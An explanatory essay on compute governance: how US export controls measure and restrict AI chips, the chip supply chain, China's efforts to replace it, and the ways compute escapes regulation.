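# Compute governance and its limits: chip export controls, data-centre location and computing in orbit

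## Why governments regulate AI through its hardware

Compute governance means steering the development of artificial intelligence (AI) by monitoring, allocating or restricting compute. Compute is the processing power that trains and runs AI models, and the chips that supply it. The United States governs compute most forcefully, and since October 2022 has restricted sales to China of the most capable AI chips and the equipment for making them. The European Union instead uses compute as a threshold for regulation. Under its AI Act, developers who train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations have extra duties to assess and reduce risk, as Ansari (2026) explains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Several governments also pay for chip factories, or for computing time for universities.

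These policies assume that governments can control hardware more easily than software. Buyers have worked around them by smuggling chips, renting them from abroad and building models that need fewer of them, and several companies now plan to put data centres in orbit. Whether the policies still work depends on how AI is made.

### Training, running and the machines for both

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers (parameters, or weights) that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. To train the network, developers start from arbitrary values and feed it huge quantities of text, images or other data. A program adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to improve the network's predictions. Engineers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes.

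Running a finished model is called inference. Each answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, but popular services answer millions of people, so inference takes most of the compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates from Amazon's cloud business, which put inference at 90% of its workload, and from Google, which put it at 60% of the energy it used for machine learning from 2019 to 2021.

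An AI chip is a processor that does a great many multiplications and additions at once. The most common kind descends from the graphics processing unit (GPU), which engineers designed to draw images on a screen and researchers began using for neural networks around 2010. The H100, made by the American company NVIDIA, is widely used, though no longer the newest. NVIDIA lists it as having 80 gigabytes of memory and drawing up to 700 watts of power.

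One such chip is far too little for a leading model, so operators connect thousands of them in a data centre, an industrial building with its own heavy-duty power supply and cooling. Sastry and colleagues give the example of an Amazon cluster of 20,000 H100s. A system of eight chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster's 2,500 systems need about 25 megawatts, as much as a town, not counting networking, storage or cooling. About 140 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023.

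The same cluster illustrates the scale of the operation counts used in AI law. In the 16-bit number format common in training, an H100 can do at most about 990 trillion operations a second. At that rate, 20,000 of them would need about 58 days to reach 10²⁶ operations. Real clusters fall well short of their theoretical peak, so the run would take months. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. No publicly known model had been trained with that many operations when Sastry and colleagues wrote in February 2024.

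Compute matters to regulators because developers have found that more of it reliably produces better models. Under the "scaling laws", a model's error on its training task falls smoothly, along a power law, as compute, data and the number of parameters grow. The compute behind notable models grew about 350-million-fold over thirteen years, doubling roughly every six months. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled only every two years or more, so developers made up the difference with larger clusters and larger budgets. The scaling laws are much less reliable for predicting which particular skills a model will have than for predicting its error, so regulators can use an operation count only as a rough guide to what a model can do.

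### Four properties of compute

A government that wants to influence who builds powerful AI could target data, algorithms, skilled people, compute or the finished model. Sastry and colleagues, nineteen researchers from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, argue that compute is the most governable of these because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and has a concentrated supply chain. They rate the alternatives as follows.

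| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The ratings are the researchers' judgements rather than measurements, and each "high" for compute needs some qualification.

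A company cannot easily hide a data centre that covers several football fields, costs up to several billion dollars and needs permits and a large grid connection. But satellite images don't show what the computers inside are doing, and most large data centres in 2024 held general-purpose computers. A determined operator could also put AI chips underground or inside another industrial site, at extra cost. As Ansari, a computing researcher at the University of Chester, points out, electricity readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and nobody has published the rate of false alarms. Detection would also become harder if developers learned to spread one training run over many small sites.

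Chips are excludable, meaning that someone can be kept from using them. Only one user can occupy a given piece of chip capacity at a time, and whoever holds the chip can disconnect it from the network or cut its power. Data and algorithms are harder to control because they can be copied at almost no cost, and the original owner cannot recall the copies. The US government learned this in the 1970s, when it tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. A trained model is also a file, so its developer can publish it or a thief can steal it. However, the power to exclude others from a chip belongs to its holder. A government shares that power only if the holder is subject to its laws or willing to cooperate, and much of the difficulty with compute governance comes from chips whose holders are in another country.

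Officials can count chips, and each model of chip has a published specification. Talent has no comparable unit, since citation counts, which are about the best measure available, favour older researchers and vary by field. A stock of hardware is also much easier to verify than a training run, because officials cannot yet measure for themselves how much computation the chips perform. Ansari reviewed policy in the EU, the US and the UK and found that all three had relied on developers' own compute figures, with no independent technical means of checking them.

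Unlike the other reasons, the concentrated supply chain is a feature of today's market and could change. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML of the Netherlands builds. Both stages of supply are chokepoints, meaning they have so few providers that whoever controls those providers can cut off everyone downstream. Ansari argues that time is short. Some proposals would build controls into the chips themselves, such as meters that count operations. Ansari cites one estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop these controls, and that wide deployment would take about four more years. The supply chain may not stay this concentrated for much longer than that.

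The four properties alone do not explain why governments should regulate an ingredient of AI when, with most products, they regulate harmful use. Sastry and colleagues argue that use is too hard to monitor, because a copy of a finished model runs on relatively few chips and anyone who has the file can make more copies. Some harms can also spread far from where the model is used, as with the design for a new pathogen. The Chemical Weapons Convention controls precursor chemicals for similar reasons. This is a good argument for monitoring the largest training runs, but doing so does little about small specialised models that are dangerous in one field. The drafters of Executive Order 14110 recognised this problem and set a threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousand times lower than the general threshold. Monitoring can also expose private or commercially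 sensitive work, and control over a scarce resource gives power to whoever exercises it. Sastry and colleagues want governments to leave consumer hardware and small-scale computing alone, and they disagree widely among themselves about which of the stronger measures would be desirable.

### How US law measures a chip

An export control needs a line between the chips that require permission and the chips that do not. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the office of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls on chips, draws that line chiefly with a figure called total processing performance, or TPP. The definition appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

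TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, added up over all the processing units on the chip.

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate, in trillions per second, for the multiply-accumulate step D = A × B + C, the basic arithmetic of neural networks. The formula doubles MacTOPS because manufacturers count each step as two operations, one multiplication and one addition, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the speed on the manufacturer's datasheet. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles.

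For the H100 the datasheet needs careful reading. In its fastest version NVIDIA lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second, with an asterisk. That rate assumes "sparsity", a shortcut by which the chip skips part of the arithmetic when enough of a network's weights are zero in a regular pattern. NVIDIA's technical description of the chip puts the gain at a doubling, and a footnote to an earlier datasheet from NVIDIA (2024) likewise tells readers to halve the figures for ordinary work. TPP leaves the shortcut out. The sum is then:

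3,958 ÷ 2 = 1,979 trillion operations a second

1,979 × 8 bits = 15,832

The H100 thus has a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the 4,800 at which the strictest category of control begins. The 16-bit figures give the same result, since the chip runs half as fast on numbers twice as long. Multiplying by bit length is meant to make chips that work in different formats comparable. However, TPP measures only arithmetic speed. It does not account for how fast a chip can fetch data from memory or exchange it with other chips, both of which affect how well thousands of chips work together.

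### The vocabulary of export control

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acts under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and its rules form the Export Administration Regulations. *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines the basic terms. An export is the shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States, in any manner. A reexport is the shipment of a regulated item from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change in the item's end user or end use within the same foreign country. A licence is permission from BIS for a transaction that the regulations would otherwise forbid.

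If a company ships a rack of H100s from California to Malaysia, the shipment is an export. If the Malaysian buyer then sells the rack to another firm in Malaysia, the sale is an in-country transfer, and if that firm sends it on to Shenzhen, the shipment is a reexport. BIS claims authority over the last two even though they happen entirely outside the United States, because its regulations cover American items wherever they are, as well as many goods that foreign factories make with American technology.

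The regulations sort countries into groups, and the most important one for chips is Country Group D:5. Learn Export Compliance's *When Is an Export Not an Export* describes it as the countries subject to US arms embargoes. The group includes China, and chip rules usually name Macau alongside China.

Recent American government documents use "super intelligence" or "SI" to mean artificial intelligence. President Trump signed an order changing the term on 29 September 2026, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), its 19 November rule on rented computing, an "advanced SI semiconductor" is an advanced AI chip. The new term can be confusing because developers generally use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand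 causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that some agencies were still writing "AI" in early December.

### Leakage

A regulated activity sometimes moves out of a rule's reach instead of stopping, which economists call leakage. If one country taxes carbon and its neighbour does not, for example, a cement maker may close its plant in the first and open another in the second. Emissions then fall in the taxing country but may not fall worldwide. Compute also moves out of regulators' reach, by several routes.

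- **Diversion:** someone passes a lawfully exported chip to a buyer or country not allowed to have it.
- **Remote access:** a user rents chips in a distant data centre and works on them over a network.
- **Siting elsewhere:** a company builds its data centre under a more convenient government.
- **Home production:** a country cut off from foreign chips makes its own.
- **Cheaper methods:** developers reach the same capability with less compute.
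- **Orbit:** prospectively, operators put the chips on satellites.

More efficient methods reduce the computing power an activity needs, without anything crossing a border, until the activity falls below the threshold or can run on chips the developer already has.

If half of the cement production moves abroad and the other half stops, the tax has still had some effect. Similarly, a chip control that makes computing scarcer or more expensive for its target may be worth having despite some leakage, but it is hard to know how many chips get through. Ansari observes that export controls depend on being able to check who is using a chip after its sale, notice when it passes through a third country, and stop a restricted company from renting equivalent computing power. The controls do not provide these abilities. The Bureau of Industry and Security tried to address two of the gaps in its November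 2026 rule. The rule requires a licence for chips bound for foreign data centres that rent out computing on a large scale to companies based in D:5 countries or Macau, and for most shipments to five countries where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion.

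## The chip supply chain and China's effort to replace it

An AI chip passes through companies in several countries before it reaches a data centre. NVIDIA's engineers in California lay out the circuit with American design software and send the files to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. NVIDIA mostly uses TSMC in Taiwan, which prints the circuit layer by layer on a silicon disc called a wafer and cuts the wafer into rectangular dies. A packager mounts one or more dies beside stacks of memory on a shared base, and an electronics manufacturer builds the packaged chips into servers.

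Printing is the hardest of these steps. A lithography machine projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, and shorter wavelengths print finer patterns. Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres, while extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and be directed by mirrors. A laser produces this light by turning about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second into glowing plasma.

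Memory matters almost as much, because a processor can't compute until its data arrives. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory dies joined by thousands of vertical connections through the silicon. It sits next to the processor and can supply trillions of bytes a second.

| Stage | Leading firms | Concentration | Main legal power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | NVIDIA; also AMD, Broadcom, Google | NVIDIA sells the most AI chips | US |
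| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | Three firms dominate | US |
| Lithography | ASML; Nikon for some DUV machines | ASML makes every commercial EUV machine | Netherlands, Japan, US |
| Other chip-making machines | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | A few firms for each process step | US, Japan |
| Fabrication | TSMC; also Samsung, Intel | TSMC had about 70% of foundry revenue in 2025 | Taiwan, US |
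| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Nearly all world supply; SK Hynix had over half in 2025 | South Korea, US |
| Packaging | TSMC, ASE, Amkor | TSMC leads for AI chips | Taiwan, US |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron, Dell, Supermicro | Many competitors | Taiwan, US, and wherever the factory stands |

The United States appears in every row, although most of the factories are in Asia. American firms had 50.7% of worldwide chip sales, according to figures the American industry's trade association gave the US government (SIA, 2025), but that includes all chips, even those for cars and washing machines. American power over AI chips comes mainly from machines and software. Every leading foundry uses American technology, so its chips can fall under US law through the foreign direct product rule. Control is weakest over server assembly, because if a government puts pressure on one assembler,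 the work will move to another.

### Why a chokepoint holds

China has money and engineers, so it may seem odd that it cannot simply build the missing stages. Much of the necessary skill is unwritten. An advanced chip takes many hundreds of process steps, and engineers find out which settings work by running wafers and studying the failures. Their progress appears in the yield, the share of dies that work. In the simplest model, defects fall at random with density D per square centimetre, and a die of area A escapes them with this probability:

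yield = e^(−D × A)

A large AI die covers about 8 square centimetres. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 45% of such dies come out clean. With 0.3, only 9% do. A factory with three times as many defects therefore gets a fifth as many perfect chips from the same silicon. (Designers recover some of the others by switching off the damaged parts.)

Replicating EUV machines is also slow. ASML worked on EUV for roughly two decades before its customers used it in mass production, and the company relied on specialised suppliers such as Zeiss, which polishes the mirrors. A country that wants its own machine also has to reproduce what these suppliers make. A factory that already owns foreign machines still needs their makers for spare parts, software and repairs, so a government can weaken the factory years after the sale by restricting this support.

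US rules restrict both chipmaking equipment and the help that American citizens and companies may give to advanced chip production in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added more types of equipment and extended US jurisdiction over equipment from third countries. It also clarified that a software licence key falls under the same control as the program or machine it unlocks, so a Chinese factory cannot count on renewing a licence for a restricted tool it already has.

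The same rule controlled exports of HBM for the first time. A month later the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the controls to parts and software that improve the precision of older DUV machines, which a factory could otherwise have upgraded past the limit. It also widened its definition of an advanced memory chip, because the first version was based on an industry model rather than on real products and had missed factories able to make memory suitable for HBM. The new definition covers any memory die with more than 3,000 vertical connections, a description that fits HBM.

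These controls depend on cooperation from allies. The Dutch government has kept ASML's EUV machines out of China since 2019, but ASML sold many DUV machines there for years, and Chinese foundries use them to make their best chips.

### The presumption against unapproved designers

China can also get advanced chips by ordering them from a foreign foundry under another name. The foundry may not know what it is making. Its contract may forbid it to analyse the customer's design file, and performance is hard to judge from the file. A customer can also order several less powerful dies and have another company combine them into one powerful chip. From October 2023, BIS told foundries to be suspicious of any product with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM. It later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could exceed its performance limit, and that Chinese buyers were working through intermediaries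 and shell companies. The chairman of the House Select Committee on China has since told BIS that exports of unpackaged dies to designers outside China let Huawei, the country's leading AI chip company, obtain millions of dies.

In January 2025 BIS reversed the burden of proof. Its foundry due diligence rule applies to logic chips of the "16/14 nanometre" generation or finer, and to any with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind found in all modern processors. When a foundry or packager exports one, the law presumes that it is a restricted data-centre chip and demands the corresponding licence. BIS chose these tests because a foundry always knows which process it used, and can establish the number of transistors with the packager. The original rule offered three ways to overcome the presumption:

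- The designer is approved or authorised. BIS's first approved list had 33 companies, among them NVIDIA, Apple and Tesla. An authorised designer has its headquarters in Taiwan or one of a group of mostly allied countries, has no parent in a D:5 country or Macau, and agrees to let the foundry report on its orders every quarter.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside the D:5 countries and Macau, and attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
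- A packager on BIS's approved list makes the same attestation.

The company estimates the count by multiplying the area of each die by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre, then adding up the dies in the package. The H100 has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres, or about 98 million per square millimetre. At that density, a single die reaches the limit at about 305 square millimetres. A package with two 200-square-millimetre dies would have about 39 billion transistors and fail, although either die would pass alone. For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029, because the transistor counts of ordinary chips are also rising.

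In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce a separate Biden-era rule on worldwide chip exports, and the committee chairman complained that foundries could no longer tell whether the due diligence rule still applied. Designers' authorised status was due to become temporary in April 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December. After that, a designer keeps the status for only 180 days, and only if it has applied for full approval.

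The November 2026 rule on remote access settled the doubt by amending the presumption. The rule closes both transistor-count routes to designers that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in certain countries (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). These are the countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which include China and Russia, plus Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil (이, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, 2026). These designers can now overcome the presumption only by being approved or authorised. According to 이, the aim is to stop Chinese investors from setting up a front company in South-East Asia and splitting an AI chip into pieces that each fall below the limit.

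Companies with a Chinese parent cannot get approval, so they must apply for a licence. This affects much more than AI. A phone or car chip with 10 billion transistors poses no threat by BIS's test, but if a Chinese company designed it for a modern process, a Taiwanese or Korean foundry must now treat it as a restricted chip. 이 expects Samsung's foundry and Korean packagers to suffer, because small designers without approved status relied on the routes that BIS has closed. Six of the 24 approved packagers are Korean.

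### How much China makes

Chinese designers are shut out of TSMC and depend on SMIC, China's largest foundry. SMIC has no EUV machines, so it prints fine patterns with DUV light by exposing the same layer several times, shifting the pattern slightly each time. Each extra exposure takes time and adds a chance of error. Neither SMIC nor Huawei publishes yields, but the Financial Times reported in February 2025 that the yield for Huawei's main AI chip was close to 40%, double that of a year earlier. This was low for a commercial product but good enough for a company with no other supplier.

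The best estimate of the result comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against roughly 6 million from NVIDIA. Huawei's flagship for the year, the Ascend 950, has half the computing speed of an H100, which NVIDIA began shipping in 2022, and about a seventh that of NVIDIA's B300. (Half an H100 is still about 7,900 on the TPP scale, so the Ascend 950 would itself need a US licence if it were American.)

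If every chip were the flagship model, Huawei's output would equal 750,000 H100s and NVIDIA's about 21 million, a ratio of 28 to 1. Somala and Bye's final estimate is roughly 25 to 1. Neither company fully discloses the production figures behind it, but NVIDIA would still be far ahead if correcting a 50% error shifted the estimate in Huawei's favour.

Other Chinese companies also produce AI chips. TMTPost's *华为43%，寒武11%*, a contributor's column from July 2026, gives Huawei 43% of SMIC's advanced capacity and its rival Cambricon 11%, with fifteen Chinese AI chip companies competing for space on the same lines. The column is weaker evidence than Epoch's model, but it allows a rough ceiling on Chinese production. If all of SMIC's remaining advanced capacity went to AI chips as good as Huawei's, China's total would be about 2.3 times Huawei's, and NVIDIA alone would still make about eleven times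 China's total. Google, Amazon and AMD add to the American total.

China looks much stronger by market share than by these numbers. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* think domestic chips could almost entirely displace NVIDIA and AMD in China. Chinese companies could supply 90% of the chips sold there while the country still has too few.

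Huawei is trying to make up for weak chips with large systems. NVIDIA's basic unit is a rack in which 72 chips exchange data at full speed. Huawei plans "SuperPoDs" of 8,192 chips. With Ascend 950s, one SuperPoD would have about sixteen times the raw computing speed of a rack of B300s but would need more than a hundred times as many chips. Somala and Bye point out that thousands of chips cannot all exchange data with one another at full speed at an acceptable cost, so Huawei gives nearby chips faster links than distant ones, and software has to distribute the work to account for the differences in link speed.

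*Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that at its annual conference in September 2026, Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by nine months, but admitted that supply could not keep up with demand. It plans to increase performance sevenfold over two generations. Since SMIC cannot shrink transistors fast enough, most of the gain must come from other changes. Huawei can put more silicon in each package, which causes more defects, or redesign the chip for arithmetic on numbers with fewer bits. It also plans to stack logic dies vertically, but not in the Ascend line until 2030. NVIDIA reportedly plans to do the same in 2028 with dies about twice as dense as Huawei's, which would increase its lead in density from twofold to fourfold.

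China could escape these limits with its own EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers in Shenzhen, some formerly at ASML, had built a prototype that generated EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Somala and Bye expect domestic versions of the advanced machines only after 2030. ASML's history suggests that the hard part is the years of work between first generating EUV light and mass production, though China has the advantage of knowing that the design works.

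### The memory shortage

By late 2026, memory probably limited Huawei more than logic dies did. Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that China's memory makers, led by CXMT and YMTC, were having a record year, but that none produced HBM in volume. Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name without saying who made it.

When Huawei presented its Ascend 960DT chip in early December, it asked potential buyers to provide the HBM themselves, as Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM*. This request suggests that Huawei probably lacks a secure supply. US controls also restrict what those customers can buy, so the request passes the problem on to them without solving it.

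Huawei is developing an alternative, a custom HBM that its engineers are due to present in February 2027 at ISSCC, the main academic conference on chip circuits. It connects to the processor through 4,096 data lines, twice as many as HBM4, the current international standard. Bandwidth is the number of lines multiplied by the speed of each, so 4,096 lines running at 4 billion bits a second carry as much as 2,048 lines running at 8 billion, about 2 trillion bytes a second. The extra lines may therefore let Huawei use slower memory dies that Chinese factories can already make. But assembly becomes harder, because the design bonds five whole wafers face to face and a misalignment can ruin many stacks at once. Presenting the design at a conference also doesn't show that Huawei can mass-produce it.

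*Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (2026), published by the Russian technology site CNews, reported in September that Chinese chipmakers had raised the price of new AI chips by as much as 50% in two months. It attributed the increase to the soaring cost of memory from global manufacturers, so export controls are not the only source of strain on China's chip supply.

### China's own chokepoints

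China also controls chokepoints in the supply chain. It refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, metals used in the strong magnets in electric motors, hard disks and chip-making machines. It also produces nearly all the world's gallium, which is used in some specialised chips.

China has used this position to weaken American rules. In May 2025 the US told the main suppliers of chip-design software to stop unlicensed sales to China. It withdrew the order in July, as part of a deal in which China agreed to resume approving rare-earth exports. The US also has an Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. On 30 September BIS published a rule that would have extended the restrictions on listed companies to firms they own by half or more. China replied on 9 October with a licensing system that closely resembled the American foreign direct product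 rule. It covered foreign-made products containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, with case-by-case review for uses in advanced chips.

After Presidents Trump and Xi met at the end of that month, China suspended its October measures for a year, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended the ownership rule until 9 November 2026. The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolongs the rule's suspension to 10 January 2027. While the rule is suspended, a listed company can place orders through a subsidiary that is not itself on the list, unless another control applies.

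Mines and refineries are easier to replicate than EUV machines, so China's leverage should weaken as other countries build their own. But that takes years, and a shortage of magnets can stop a car factory within weeks. This makes China's threat more immediate than America's, which slows an industry down.

Beijing's other countermeasure is to refuse the chips it is offered. In 2025 Chinese regulators urged large technology companies not to buy the H20, a weaker chip that NVIDIA had designed for sale in China under the US limits, and the government told state-funded data centres to use domestic chips. The US loosened its policy in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for NVIDIA's H200, a much stronger chip, and its equivalents. NVIDIA still continued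 to lose ground in China. In June, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reported that geopolitics and China's push for self-reliance were speeding up the company's retreat.

### Do the controls speed up substitution?

Critics, of whom NVIDIA's chief executive Jensen Huang is the best known, argue that the controls give Chinese chipmakers customers that subsidies could not buy. Chinese internet companies had little reason to struggle with Huawei's software while they could get the best foreign chips. Without those chips they had to use it, and each company that adapts its programs to Huawei's Ascend chips makes the work easier for the next. Chip factories likewise used to prefer foreign machines and now have to help Chinese toolmakers improve theirs. BIS's own account from December 2024 supports part of this argument, describing how China responded to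 the equipment controls with more research, more factories and money for domestic toolmakers.

The industry also makes a financial argument. SIA told the US government that about 70% of American chip companies' revenue comes from customers abroad, and that expansion at home may not be profitable without them. This argument was less persuasive for AI chips in 2026. Before selling H200s to China, an exporter had to certify that the order would not divert foundry capacity from similar or better chips, a condition that makes sense only if capacity is scarce. If it is, a company that loses Chinese customers can sell to other buyers instead and loses little revenue.

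Defenders of the controls reply that China wanted independence anyway. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), China's leaders have sought an "independent and controllable" chip industry for decades. BIS is not a neutral source, but China did set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, eight years before the first AI chip controls. Stronger evidence is that the Chinese government resisted purchases of the H20 and H200 after the US relaxed the controls. If the controls had been the main thing pushing Chinese buyers towards Huawei, relaxing them should have brought the buyers back. But Beijing may have felt able to refuse the chips only because the controls had already forced Huawei to improve and shown how unreliable American supply could be.

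The critics' argument is much stronger against controls on chips than against controls on equipment. A ban on selling chips creates demand for Chinese substitutes, while a ban on selling the machines limits how many substitutes anyone can make, however high the demand. China had plenty of demand in 2026, with fifteen AI chip companies competing for one foundry's lines, prices rising and a flagship chip for sale without its memory. The November change to the foundry rule is likely to increase competition for SMIC's lines, since Chinese designers of phone and car chips who lose access to TSMC and Samsung will turn to SMIC as well. That gives SMIC more revenue to invest but leaves less capacity for AI chips in the short run.

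So the controls have probably strengthened China's determination and its toolmakers, while holding down its output for now. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on which years matter most. Somala and Bye think Huawei will "almost certainly not" catch up, and will remain about four years behind NVIDIA in both chip performance and total production until 2030. Even with that lag, Huawei's output would grow rapidly, and in 2030 it would make about as much computing power as NVIDIA did in 2026, the equivalent of some 20 million H100s a year.

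## How a chip export control works

The United States restricts which chips and chipmaking machines China can buy. To find out whether a shipment needs a licence, an exporter checks whether US law covers the chip, whether the chip exceeds certain performance limits, where it is going and who owns the buyer. If the shipment needs a licence, approval depends on how strictly officials judge the application. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has changed all of these rules since October 2022, more than once because NVIDIA had designed a chip to fit just under the old limits.

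### What brings a chip under US law

American export law applies to American-made items anywhere in the world, but TSMC makes most AI chips in Taiwan, so BIS uses two further tests to decide whether the law covers goods made abroad.

Under the de minimis rule, a foreign product falls under US law if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value:

share = value of controlled American parts ÷ value of the whole product

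The de minimis limit on controlled American content is 25% of a product's value for most destinations and 10% for a few under near-total embargo, such as Iran and North Korea. If a German firm builds a $100,000 machine with $20,000 of controlled American parts, the share is 20%, so under this test the firm can sell the machine to China without American permission but not to Iran. BIS sometimes removes this allowance. Its November 2026 control on data centres that rent computing to Chinese companies has no de minimis level, as Morrison Foerster point out, so an American-origin chip stays under that control even inside a foreign-made server.

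The foreign direct product rule goes further by claiming US control over foreign-made goods whose makers used American technology or equipment, even if the goods contain no American parts. It covers an AI chip that exceeds the performance limits if the chip is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a factory whose essential equipment is such a product. NVIDIA's H200 exceeds the limits and meets this second condition. Its designers used American software, and TSMC etches and inspects the wafers with machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. The rule would also cover a chip above the limits that a Korean company designed and TSMC made.

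The rule dates from 1959 but mattered little to the chip industry until 2020, when BIS wrote a version aimed at Huawei. TSMC had been making Huawei's chips lawfully because their American content was below the de minimis level. Under the new version, TSMC's use of American machines brought the chips under US law, and it stopped taking Huawei's orders. BIS added a version for AI chips in October 2022 and extended it to every destination in January 2025. Morrison Foerster note that the November 2026 rule keeps this worldwide scope. A chip shipped from Taiwan to Germany therefore stays under US law. It needs no licence for that trip, but its owner may need one to send it on to another country.

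American officials have no police powers in Taiwan, but a foundry there that ignored the rule would risk losing American machines, spare parts and customers. No leading foundry could survive that for long.

### How performance limits shape the chips

In October 2022 BIS restricted chips that had both a performance score of at least 4,800, calculated much like today's total processing performance (TPP), and links to other chips that could carry at least 600 gigabytes a second. NVIDIA's leading AI chip at the time, the A100, scored 4,992 and had links of exactly 600 gigabytes a second. NVIDIA slowed the links to 400, kept the chip's computing performance the same and sold the result in China as the A800. It then made the H800 from the H100 in the same way. Slower links were supposed to hold back training, which is spread across many chips, but engineers can partly compensate by reorganising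 the work. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

A year after the first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) amended it. BIS dropped the condition on links, which took away the advantage of the A800 and H800, and added a measure called performance density:

performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip's logic dies in square millimetres

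Only dies with modern, non-planar transistors count. The strictest category now covers data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. The density test stops a company from selling a powerful chip in pieces. If a designer cut an H100 into eight equal parts, each would have a TPP of only 1,979 but the same density as the whole chip, 19.4, so it would still need a licence.

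A lighter category covers chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. NVIDIA designed the H20 to avoid both. It does 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second on a die of 814 square millimetres, which gives:

TPP = 148 × 16 = 2,368

performance density = 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9

The H20 thus fell 32 points below the first limit. At that TPP, any die smaller than 740 square millimetres would have exceeded the density limit, so NVIDIA had to use a large, expensive die for a chip with 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed.

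The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. Its arithmetic speed is the same, so its TPP is also 15,832, nearly seven times that of the H20. The B200, from NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, has a TPP more than twice that of the H200.

| Chip | TPP | Links (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Treatment of sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | about 2,000 | Restricted from October 2022 |
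| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | about 2,000 | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 3,350 | Restricted from October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 3,350 | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | Allowed until April 2025, then by licence |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 4,800 | Case-by-case review from January 2026 |
| B200 | about 36,000 | 1,800 | about 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

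The H20 scored low on the rule's measure and was poor for training, but it could beat the H100 at some kinds of inference. When a language model writes an answer for one user, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again for each new word or part of a word. For a model that takes up 70 gigabytes, memory speed alone would limit an H100 to about 48 such steps a second and an H20 to about 57. In April 2025 the US government told NVIDIA that the H20 needed a licence after all, and the company took a charge of $4.5 billion, largely for stock it could no longer sell. The government relented in July.

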